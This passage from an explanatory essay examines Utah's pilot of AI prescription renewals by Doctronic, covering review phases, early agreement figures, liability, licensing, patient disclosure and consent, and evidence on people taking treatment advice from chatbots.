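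Pharmacists provide a further check. Each renewal they receive is labeled as coming from an AI system, and they can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the observation that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the software can't. This helps only if the pharmacist takes the reading, because simply filling the prescription adds no new information.

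Review by Doctronic's doctors shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Reviews of this size can miss rare dangers. If doctors check 250 renewals and find nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, because at that rate a sample of 250 would contain no dangerous renewals one time in 20. In the third phase, suppose the software approves 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous. Doctors who review a random 5% have only a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Reviewing 10% raises the chance to 65%.

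The agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and the agreement has at least nine classes. Counting by class is much safer, because with a single total, doctors might see only a few patients on blood thinners before the software began renewing those drugs without review.

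### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. The table scales these percentages to 1,000 requests.

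| Software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 |

Doctronic's software clearly did some useful sorting. It matched the doctors on 848 requests, while a program that approved everything would have matched them on 742. The software also held back about three quarters (193 of 258) of the requests that doctors thought were not ready for renewal.

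Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure, 97%, which counts every renewal that either of two doctors found appropriate. The second doctor looked at a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If both doctors decided by tossing coins, the first would approve half of the renewals and the second would approve half of the rest, for a total of 75%.

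Even the 91% is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each case using the information the software had gathered. If a woman's kidneys have begun to fail and she doesn't know it, her answers won't reveal this to the software or to a doctor who reads them. Both will then approve a renewal that a recent blood test would have stopped. The doctors also knew they were reviewing an AI's decision, and experiments have shown that plausible advice sways doctors even when it is wrong.

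The absence of reported harm has a similar weakness. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months the state knew of no serious safety incidents. But a clinician had authorised every renewal in that period, so the record reflects the software and the doctors together and cannot show what would have happened without the doctors.

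In the latest figures, which cover January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and the software completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which draws on reporting by the public radio station KUER. That share is far below 72%, probably because the two figures count different things. Some patients may have given up or failed the identity check before the software reached a recommendation. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the software over safety. That is a little over 2% if the reviews covered every completed renewal, and more if they covered fewer. These disagreements don't show that patients were harmed, but even 2% would be worrying for a service that plans to stop checking most of its decisions.

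### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

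The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That review was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it did not address the objection to the third phase, in which most renewals would go out without a doctor's review.

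The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on that later stage. In a June letter to the board, it opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe and effective. It argued that agreement with doctors is not enough evidence by itself, and that evaluators should also look for important problems the software misses and renewals it wrongly refuses.

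The most serious clinical objection is that the software may be missing records. It can access what a pharmacy dispensed and what the patient types, but public documents do not show that it can access laboratory results or a doctor's notes. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that the software's rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have.

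Utah considered requiring access to each patient's health record but decided against it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) instead recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and record the reason if they decline. Officials' main reasons were that the list of permitted drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring, and that doctors often approve ordinary renewals without a full record too, for instance when working through a colleague's queue of requests.

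The first ground is weak because the list included levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, which both require blood tests for safe use. In the same memorandum, officials proposed requiring current laboratory results before the software could renew certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of the diuretic chlorthalidone. They also proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the state later dropped two drugs from the list.

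The second ground is better, because the pilot should be compared with the care that patients actually get. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Without a renewal by software, one of them might run out of blood pressure tablets. A patient who already sees a doctor twice a year has less to gain and may miss a check-up. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for one. A doctor covering for a colleague can also open the chart if something looks wrong. Nobody has measured how often software or doctors renew a drug they shouldn't, and the state had planned to measure most of the benefits only in later phases.

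### Who would pay for a mistake

The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI system. But the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the software approved. It also exempted the software from the usual requirement to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. A patient who wanted to prove that the software had ignored her answers might therefore depend on the company's logs.

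When officials reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, they found that the company denied any liability for malpractice, denied that its service created a doctor-patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renews one drug every month pays $24 in six months, so her cap would be $200, far less than the cost of treating a serious bleed. The officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. They were right, because a company that asks patients to rely on its judgement should be accountable for it. A commentary by Jaiswal and colleagues, published at the end of August, still described a cap on damages, along with compulsory arbitration.

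### Where the experiment stands

In August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase and the state had set up a joint working group with the licensing board. The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open to patients in mid-November 2026.

Utah went beyond renewals on 5 October, when Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions for acne, limited to eight creams and gels. A doctor reviews prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients, reviews them weekly after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks at least 10% each month. A second company, August AI, plans to renew about 148 drugs for chronic conditions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's agreement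 has clearer liability terms and provides for outside evaluation. The licensing board met Nolla before the launch and chose the doctor who oversees its reviews. These changes address some of the complaints about Doctronic, and acne cream is a sensible place to begin because its usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

### Whether human review makes care worse

The doctors' organisations assume that a human check makes software safer. Emanuel, Khosla and their co-authors deny this in their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, and their argument has three steps:

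1. AI already equals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. The gap will widen as AI improves and doctors who lean on it lose skill.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. Adding a doctor to correct the AI will therefore tend to make care worse.

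They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030, according to Axios. Khosla has a financial interest in that conclusion because his firm invests in medical AI companies and backed OpenAI early. The American Medical Association, the essay's most prominent critic, represents doctors, who have an interest in the opposite conclusion. Both arguments still need to be judged on their merits.

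The second step matters most. The broadest evidence for it is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The losses appeared in decision-making tasks and when the AI was the better of the two. When the people were better, adding AI improved the results.

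The medical trials of GPT-4 and ChatGPT fit this pattern, since the model alone did at least as well as doctors who used it. But Vaccaro and colleagues' figures are averages over the ways of working that researchers happened to test, in studies published before mid-2023. They show that people often combine their judgement with AI badly, which doesn't mean that every form of review must fail. People who used AI in those experiments also did better on average than people without it, so a hospital that gave AI to doctors who had been working without it would still expect an improvement.

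The essay's contrast between AI alone and AI with a doctor also omits a third arrangement, which Utah is building. The software handles cases that look routine and refers the rest to a doctor, who decides. In most of the experiments behind the second step, a person took part in every decision, so those experiments provide little evidence about a doctor who sees only the 28% of requests that the software refers to her.

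Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, disputes the first step. He cites decades of efforts to improve hospital care that often raised performance on measurable tasks without improving patient outcomes. Many of the studies that favour AI measure performance on such tasks, often with simulated patients. His example is the Kenyan trial, where the software improved treatment plans on paper but did not detectably reduce treatment failures.

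Ranji is right about what kind of evidence is missing, but the Kenyan trial is not clear evidence against Emanuel and Khosla. A supporter of autonomous AI could blame the result on the clinical officers, who often ignored sound advice. The trial did not test treatment by the software alone, so it cannot show whether patients would have done better or worse without the officers.

In a different reply, John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, which he called an art. That may be true, but Emanuel and Khosla limit their claim to cognitive tasks, and a patient who needs a prescription renewed at midnight may want nothing more. Whyte made a stronger point to the *Los Angeles Times*, according to HealthDay, when he said that AI that practises alone should meet standards as high as those for doctors, and that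 he doubts it can.

### Testing the argument on renewals

Utah's results allow a rough test of whether review is worthwhile. Of every 720 renewals that the software recommended, the first doctor questioned about 65. If the 97% figure applies to the same renewals, a second doctor also questioned about 22 of those 65 and would have approved the other 43. Review therefore delayed about two acceptable renewals for each doubtful one. Leaving aside the doctors' time, review does more good than harm if a wrong renewal is more than about twice as harmful as an unnecessary delay.

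Having a doctor review the system's decision to renew a prescription probably isn't worthwhile for vitamin D, because wrongly renewing or refusing it matters little and the doctor's time costs money. A blood thinner is harder, since renewing it for a patient who has begun to bleed could kill her, but so could letting her run out. In that case, how the clinic handles the delay matters more than how accurate the review is. Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of many drugs without a prescriber's approval. If the patient can take that supply home while a doctor checks her latest blood test, an unnecessary delay does her little harm, and review becomes clearly worthwhile. An equally accurate review would do harm if it left her without tablets over a weekend.

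These figures are accurate only if the second doctor was right, which only evidence from patients could confirm. The state could get that evidence by randomly assigning eligible requests to the software alone or to the software with a doctor's review, and counting missed doses, emergency visits and dangerous test results over the next three months. If 1% of patients came to harm with review and 1.5% without it, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 7,700 patients in each group. At the pace of its first nine months, Doctronic's pilot would take more than 19 years to enrol them, so the state would have to pool several companies' pilots or test the software inside a large health system.

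### Licensing software to practise

If some systems prove good enough to act alone, a temporary waiver of the law is a poor way to govern them. In *JAMA* in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about where medicine is heading. Wachter expects the best care to come from doctors with AI and has called care by AI alone medicine's "economy class". Their shared support for licensing suggests that the case for it doesn't depend on how the debate about human review is settled.

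Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania says Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). He wants common standards for deciding when such a system is ready to practise. In August, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on the option of evaluating medical devices based on generative AI much as examiners evaluate doctors.

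The comparison with doctors works well in some respects. A trainee treats patients under close supervision and gains independence as she builds a record, and Utah's three phases follow the same pattern. A licence could also name the decisions it covers, so software permitted to renew a statin would need further evidence before it could renew a blood thinner.

Licensing works less well for updates, because a company can replace its model overnight, while a doctor changes little in the month after she passes her examinations. Mello warns that companies may change a system substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its referrals too cautious. That could spare some of the 87 patients in every 1,000 whom the software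 referred unnecessarily. But the retuned software could also approve renewals for some of the 193 whom it was right to refer, and nobody could tell how many from the doctors' reviews of the old version. A licence should therefore cover one version of the software for one list of decisions, and any change that makes the software approve more should require another full review.

A regulator would also need the power to suspend a program's licence. When a doctor loses her licence, only her own patients have to find someone else, but if one program handled most of a state's prescription renewals, suspending it would leave all of its patients without a prescriber on the same day. The regulator would have to arrange in advance for pharmacists or clinics to take over.

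## Telling patients about the AI and choosing a treatment with them

Someone who renews a prescription through Doctronic knows that software is handling the request because she applied to it herself, but a patient may never find out that her doctor consulted a recommendation system. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of American adults think it extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them about using AI in their care, while 46% are unsure whether anyone has done so. A doctor who does tell a patient has to decide how much to say, and what to do with a recommendation that aims at a result the patient may not want.

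### What patients say they would accept

In November 2026, the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America released surveys of 5,330 American adults and 1,007 clinicians. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of the adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override those decisions. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

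| Who decides | Comfortable for scans | Comfortable for medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a doctor able to override it | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor, with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI, with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

People were at least as comfortable when AI chose a drug and a doctor could veto it as when a doctor chose it with AI's help. The doctor's ability to step in seems to reassure them, whoever makes the first choice. Many probably assume that the doctor would notice a mistake, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that doctors often wouldn't.

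Only 36% of the clinicians thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Thompson calls this a 20-point gap, but subtracting a share of clinicians from a share of patients (56%) means little. If every clinician's patients resembled the national sample, all the clinicians should have said yes. Patients differ between practices, so some of the clinicians who said no were presumably right. Still, clinicians as a group appear to underestimate their patients' openness.

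Patients appear much warier in other surveys. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 30% said they would be comfortable. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who are comfortable at one in four.

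The wording probably explains much of the difference, because Pew's question about comfort didn't mention that a doctor could override the AI. When Pew asked the same people about particular tasks and offered "a human does a final review" as an option, 50% were open to AI making a diagnosis and 70% to AI ordering prescription refills. The trend over time is also unclear. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes patients as growing more comfortable, but a survey by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that openness to AI in health care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

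A doctor also can't safely guess from a patient's age how comfortable they are with AI, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 68% of adults under 30 were uncomfortable, the highest share of any age group, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. The gap by income was larger, with 43% of upper-income adults comfortable and 22% of lower-income adults.

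### What changes patients' trust

One reason for patients' unease about medical AI is that they expect it to treat them as an average patient and overlook what they see as unusual about their circumstances. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge proposed this explanation in 2019 and called it "uniqueness neglect". In one of their experiments, 40% of students signed up for a free stress assessment when they expected a doctor to carry it out, compared with 26% when they expected a computer to.

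The belief is partly right, since the AI Clinician, for example, gives the same advice to everyone it places in the same group. But doctors also rely on averages when they apply a trial's results. A doctor can answer the worry by telling the patient which facts about him the software used and which she considered herself.

How the doctor uses the software also matters to patients. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on this in Germany. Both were about diagnosing eye problems, and no comparable experiment seems to have tested treatment advice. In the first, 489 people each imagined being the patient in four consultations, such as an emergency with a detached retina. Each person was randomly assigned to read about a doctor who worked without AI, one whose AI highlighted features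 in the retinal images, or one whose AI also suggested a diagnosis. They then rated the consultation from 1 to 7.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | AI highlights features | AI also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the decision | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthiness of the doctor | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Feeling that the care neglects what is unique about me | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.62 | 5.42 |

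The first three differences are statistically significant and the last is not. Trust fell by about a third of a point, but people remained nearly as willing to follow the doctor's advice.

The second experiment, with 570 people, replicated these results and also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered the ratings when the doctor read it alongside the images, but not when the doctor had first assessed the images alone. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, which is a reasonable fear because wrong advice can mislead clinicians.

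A doctor who decides before looking at the software can therefore reassure patients by telling them so. This is another reason to decide first, which may make her decisions slightly less accurate but keeps her opinion independent.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how people trade such features against each other. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine an AI system diagnosing a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits that differed at random in six features, and chose one visit from each pair. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a visit, averaged over the other features.

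| Feature | Compared with | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
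| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's made a difference of 13.4 points, less than having a clinician in the room. Every visit in the study involved AI, so the results don't show how many people would have preferred to avoid it. The study also presented the AI's performance as fact, whereas real patients would hear about it from a doctor or a company and have to decide whether to believe it.

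People rated AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy patients no lower than AI whose training data they were told nothing about, and they rated both below AI trained on representative data. They may assume the data are unrepresentative unless told otherwise. If so, a hospital loses little by admitting a known gap in the data.

Patients may judge their doctor more harshly when the software disagrees. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which participants had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by an LLM. Participants saw the doctor as lazier when an AI disagreed with it, and uncertainty rose too. Because the doctor was a language model and the subject was stress, this is weak evidence about how a patient would judge a human surgeon who overrode a program, but it suggests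 that a doctor who mentions a disagreement should also explain it.

### Trust in the doctor, the software and the hospital

A patient who says he trusts the AI may mean that he trusts the person using it. Berger, Håland and Solbjør (2025), in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, interviewed 18 Norwegian men after an AI tool had helped to diagnose their cancer. The men relied on health professionals to explain and endorse the tool, and they wanted a human to check its results. They forgave human errors more readily than the AI's. One man explained his trust by describing good experiences with hernia, knee and shoulder operations at several hospitals. All 18 had agreed to the use of AI and then volunteered for an interview, so they were probably more favourable towards it than most patients.

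Benjamin's operations are good evidence about Norwegian surgeons but no evidence about the software. Trusting a doctor mostly means expecting her to act in the patient's interest. Bracic and colleagues note that this trust tends to depend more on her empathy, communication and knowledge of the patient than on her competence. Confidence in the software should depend on how often it is right about patients like Benjamin, which he can't judge by talking to his doctor. Trusting the hospital means expecting that somebody chose the system carefully, tests each update and will answer for mistakes. Any of the three can be justified when the others aren't; for example, a kind and honest doctor may be using a program that her hospital has never tested.

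Berger and colleagues also separate trust from acceptance, since a patient with no alternative may accept AI that he doesn't trust. His signature on a form is therefore poor evidence of trust.

Patients extend their trust in a doctor to the software she uses, so she should vouch only for what she knows about it. If, for example, the hospital tested the program on 300 of its past cases and found few serious mistakes, she can tell the patient that. If she has read only the company's brochure, she should say that she doesn't know how good the program is and explain her own reasons for the treatment.

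### Whether consent requires disclosure

Consent to treatment is valid only if the patient understands what the treatment involves, its main risks and the alternatives. It is less clear that the patient must also understand how the doctor arrived at the recommendation.

The simplest argument for disclosure is that patients want it. In a Sacred Heart University poll of 1,500 American adults reported by TechTarget, 88% wanted to know about the use of AI and 83% wanted a right to opt out. Clinicians seem to disclose it less often than patients would like. *Medical AI needs bedside manners* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the share of AI-using professionals who inform their patients at 55%. But people may want information that doesn't affect whether they should accept a treatment. A patient might also like to know how well his surgeon slept, but few people think he must be told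 for his consent to an operation to be valid.

A better argument for disclosure is that it lets patients catch mistakes. If a woman learns that the program ranked her options using her medical record, she can point out that she stopped taking one of the listed drugs in March. She can also ask what outcome the program was designed to improve, which matters if she cares more about a different one. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients have a right to refuse the use of AI in planning their treatment. Patients can exercise that right only if they know AI is being used.

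Doctors, however, consult reference books, colleagues and risk calculators every day without telling their patients. Hatherley, who argued that patients can rely on medical AI but not trust it, has also rejected a general duty to disclose its use. He thinks requiring disclosure could even harm patients, because a doctor or hospital could use the notice to avoid blame for using the system badly. That danger is real if disclosure is only a sentence deep in an admission form. Another objection is that patients who hear about AI will lose trust and refuse good treatment. Schaffernak and colleagues' results give this little support, since trust fell slightly and willingness to follow the advice barely changed. But their participants only imagined being ill, and people who are ill may behave differently.

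The comparison with reference books holds only when the doctor can defend the treatment without the software. Otherwise the patient is relying on the software, whether or not he knows it. A doctor should tell the patient about the AI if it changed her recommendation, if she couldn't justify the recommendation without it, or if it aims for a result he might not want. She should also answer honestly if he asks. She doesn't need to mention a program that checks for drug interactions in the background and finds none. If she records her own plan before seeing the AI's advice, she will know which recommendations it changed. When a patient is too ill to take part, as the man with sepsis may be, she can explain the AI's role to him or his family later.

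The same test applies when the clinician overrides the software. If the software recommended a drug because it used an old kidney result, the patient gains little from hearing about the override. If her choice differs from the recommendation because the evidence is uncertain or because she gives a side effect different weight than the software does, he needs to know that he has a real choice.

Some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. In 2020, the legal scholar Glenn Cohen concluded that existing consent law would usually not require a doctor to mention AI, though the answer could change if the patient asked or the system played an unusually large part. Some newer statutes do require disclosure. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to disclose to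 patients any use of AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from their records. California requires clinics to disclose when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed the message.

States are quickly passing more laws. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites a count of 115 AI-related measures that 30 states passed in 2026, with disclosure among the most common subjects. California also passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. But a duty to disclose is narrower than a duty to obtain consent. A doctor can obey the Texas law by telling the patient about the AI, even if the patient would rather the doctor hadn't used it.

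### The values inside a ranking

In 2019, the ethicist Rosalind McDougall gave the best-known argument that such systems threaten patients' choices, using Watson for Oncology as her example. A program that ranks treatments needs a criterion, and in McDougall's account Watson's was longer life. But some patients would give up months of life to avoid a harsh treatment. If the doctor presents the top option as the best one, the patient's own priorities enter the decision late or not at all. McDougall worried that medicine would drift into "computer knows best" after spending decades moving away from doctors deciding for their patients.

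The problem is easy to see in a formula. Suppose a program scores each treatment by the harm it expects:

harm(a) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(a)

Here a is a treatment, pₖ(a) is the probability of a bad outcome k after that treatment, and wₖ is how bad that outcome is. The probabilities are matters of fact that developers can estimate from evidence, but the weights are value judgements. A program that ranks treatments only by survival still depends on value judgements, because it sets the weight of every other outcome to zero.

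Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decisions. Watson only ranked treatments, and the doctor and patient could still choose something else. He also argued that machine learning might even serve individual patients better by tailoring its advice to them. He is right that a ranking isn't a decision, but McDougall's worry remains, because clinicians often follow advice without seeing what is wrong with it, and a weight hidden in a ranking is particularly hard to notice.

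McDougall's own solution was to make patients' values an input. The program would keep its probabilities fixed and let each patient set the weights, so that the ranking changed with the patient's priorities. This is a good solution where it is possible, and it could improve on ordinary consultations, in which doctors often apply their own weights without mentioning them. But patients can weight only the outcomes that the developers measured. If the records don't show whether patients could still climb their own stairs, the ranking can't take that into account. People also give different answers when a question changes from "how many survive" to "how many die", so a number typed into a form may not be a settled preference. Where the weights matter, it is safer for the screen to show the probabilities for each treatment and leave the ranking to the doctor and the patient.

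### Two men with the same cancer

Suppose Alan and Ravi are both 64 and have the same small cancer, confined to the prostate. Both also have a bowel disease that makes radiotherapy a poor choice, so their options are surgery and active monitoring, which means regular tests, with treatment if the cancer grows. The best evidence on these options comes from the British ProtecT trial, which randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy.

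| Outcome in the trial | Monitoring | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer spread within 15 years | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Death from prostate cancer within 15 years | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Wearing pads for leaking urine after 6 years | 8% | 17% |
| Erections firm enough for sex after 6 years | 30% | 17% |

The difference in deaths was not statistically significant, so the calculation leaves it out. Monitoring has also improved since the trial began, so it may be safer now.

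Suppose the hospital's program ranks treatments only by how well they stop the cancer from spreading, and it ranks surgery first for both men. When the doctor asks what matters to them, both say spreading cancer would be about five times as bad as needing pads. Alan is a widower and says sex no longer matters to him. Ravi says losing his erections would be twice as bad as needing pads.

For every 100 men, surgery prevents 4.7 cases of spreading cancer, which Alan and Ravi both count as 4.7 × 5 = 23.5 units of harm. It also leaves 9 more men wearing pads, which is 9 units of harm, so surgery is clearly better for Alan. Ravi also counts the 13 more men left without erections, at 2 units each. That brings his total harm from surgery to 9 + 26 = 35 units, so monitoring is better for him.

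The doctor might say to Alan: "The hospital has a computer program that puts surgery first for you. It ranks treatments only by whether the cancer spreads, so I wanted to hear what you care about before I agreed with it. If 100 men like you have the operation, the cancer spreads in about 5 of them over 15 years. If they have regular checks instead, it spreads in about 9. Either way, about 97 of the 100 won't die of it in that time. But six years after surgery, about 17 in 100 men wear pads, compared with 8 in 100 who have regular checks, and more men lose their erections. You've told me you could live with that, so I'd recommend the operation too. You don't have to decide today."

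She might tell Ravi, "The program puts surgery first for you as well, but I don't recommend it. The program and I agree about your cancer, but it doesn't count what the operation could do to your sex life, and you've told me that this matters a great deal. Six years on, about 30 in 100 men who started with regular checks could still have sex, compared with 17 in 100 who had surgery. The risk of waiting is that the cancer spreads in about 9 in 100 men instead of 5. We'd keep testing you, and you could have the operation later if the cancer grew or you changed your mind. In the trial, about six in ten men who started with checks eventually had treatment. Does that sound right to you, or have I misunderstood what worries you most?"

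Her last question matters because a small change in Ravi's weights can change which treatment is better for him. With his other weights unchanged, the better choice switches from surgery to monitoring once he rates losing erections as about 1.1 times as bad as needing pads. If he hesitates over the comparison, she should ask the question another way, perhaps by having him picture an ordinary week after each treatment, and give him time to talk to his wife.

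Alan may hear all this and still choose monitoring because he hates hospitals. Funer and Wiesing point out that doctors are free to decide only in ways that serve the patient's good, whereas patients may choose against good reasons, even arbitrarily. The doctor should check that Alan understands the figures and then arrange the monitoring. She should also record that the choice was his, so that the reviewers who audit overrides don't count it as her mistake or the program's.

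## When patients take treatment advice directly from a chatbot

Alan and Ravi heard the program's recommendation from a doctor who had examined them and asked what mattered to them. Many people now take treatment questions straight to a chatbot. Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure has felt dizzy for three days and asks ChatGPT whether to stop taking it. A doctor would measure her blood pressure and ask about other symptoms, but the chatbot has only what she types. If she has had diarrhoea all week and doesn't mention it because it seems unrelated, the advice won't take it into account. She will judge that advice mostly by how it reads, and nobody will check it before she acts.

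### How many people ask, and what they do next

In a poll of 1,343 American adults, KFF (2026) found that 32% had used a chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. About 19% of all adults had used one to understand or compare treatments for a physical problem, and 16% to help decide whether to seek care. Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider.

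West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days did not see a provider they would otherwise have seen. The press release projects this to 14 million Americans, but it also estimates that 66 million have used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million.

It is harder to say how often people change a treatment. Flux Magazine's *The US Trusts the Chatbot It Also Doubts* cites a survey by SingleCare, a prescription discount company, in which 46% of adults had asked AI about their medication and 49% of those had adjusted how they took a prescription. The adjustment could be anything from taking a tablet with food to stopping it. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), a small academic survey, found that 30 of 63 chatbot users had followed the advice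 and 12 had checked it elsewhere. The exact rates are uncertain, but acting on a chatbot's advice is clearly common.

### Where the information gets lost

The best test of such conversations is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

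The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. They also named the condition less often than people who used search engines, who succeeded more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

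When the models worked with a person, their accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points in naming the condition and by 12 in choosing the course of action. But their accuracy on the course of action was lower to begin with. Even if every conversation had gone perfectly, the advice about what to do would have been wrong more than four times in ten.

A press release by Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, describes failures by both participants and models. Participants often didn't know which facts the model needed, tended to supply facts a few at a time, and sometimes ignored a correct answer. The models gave very different answers when the wording changed slightly, and mixed good and bad advice in ways that participants struggled to tell apart.

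In an example from Science News, two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised getting help immediately. The other called it "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient. Suddenness is one of the main signs of such a bleed, but someone without medical training may not know to mention it.

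The participants were not ill, so they had less reason to persist than someone in pain. But doctors had already picked out and written down the important symptoms, which nobody does for a real patient.

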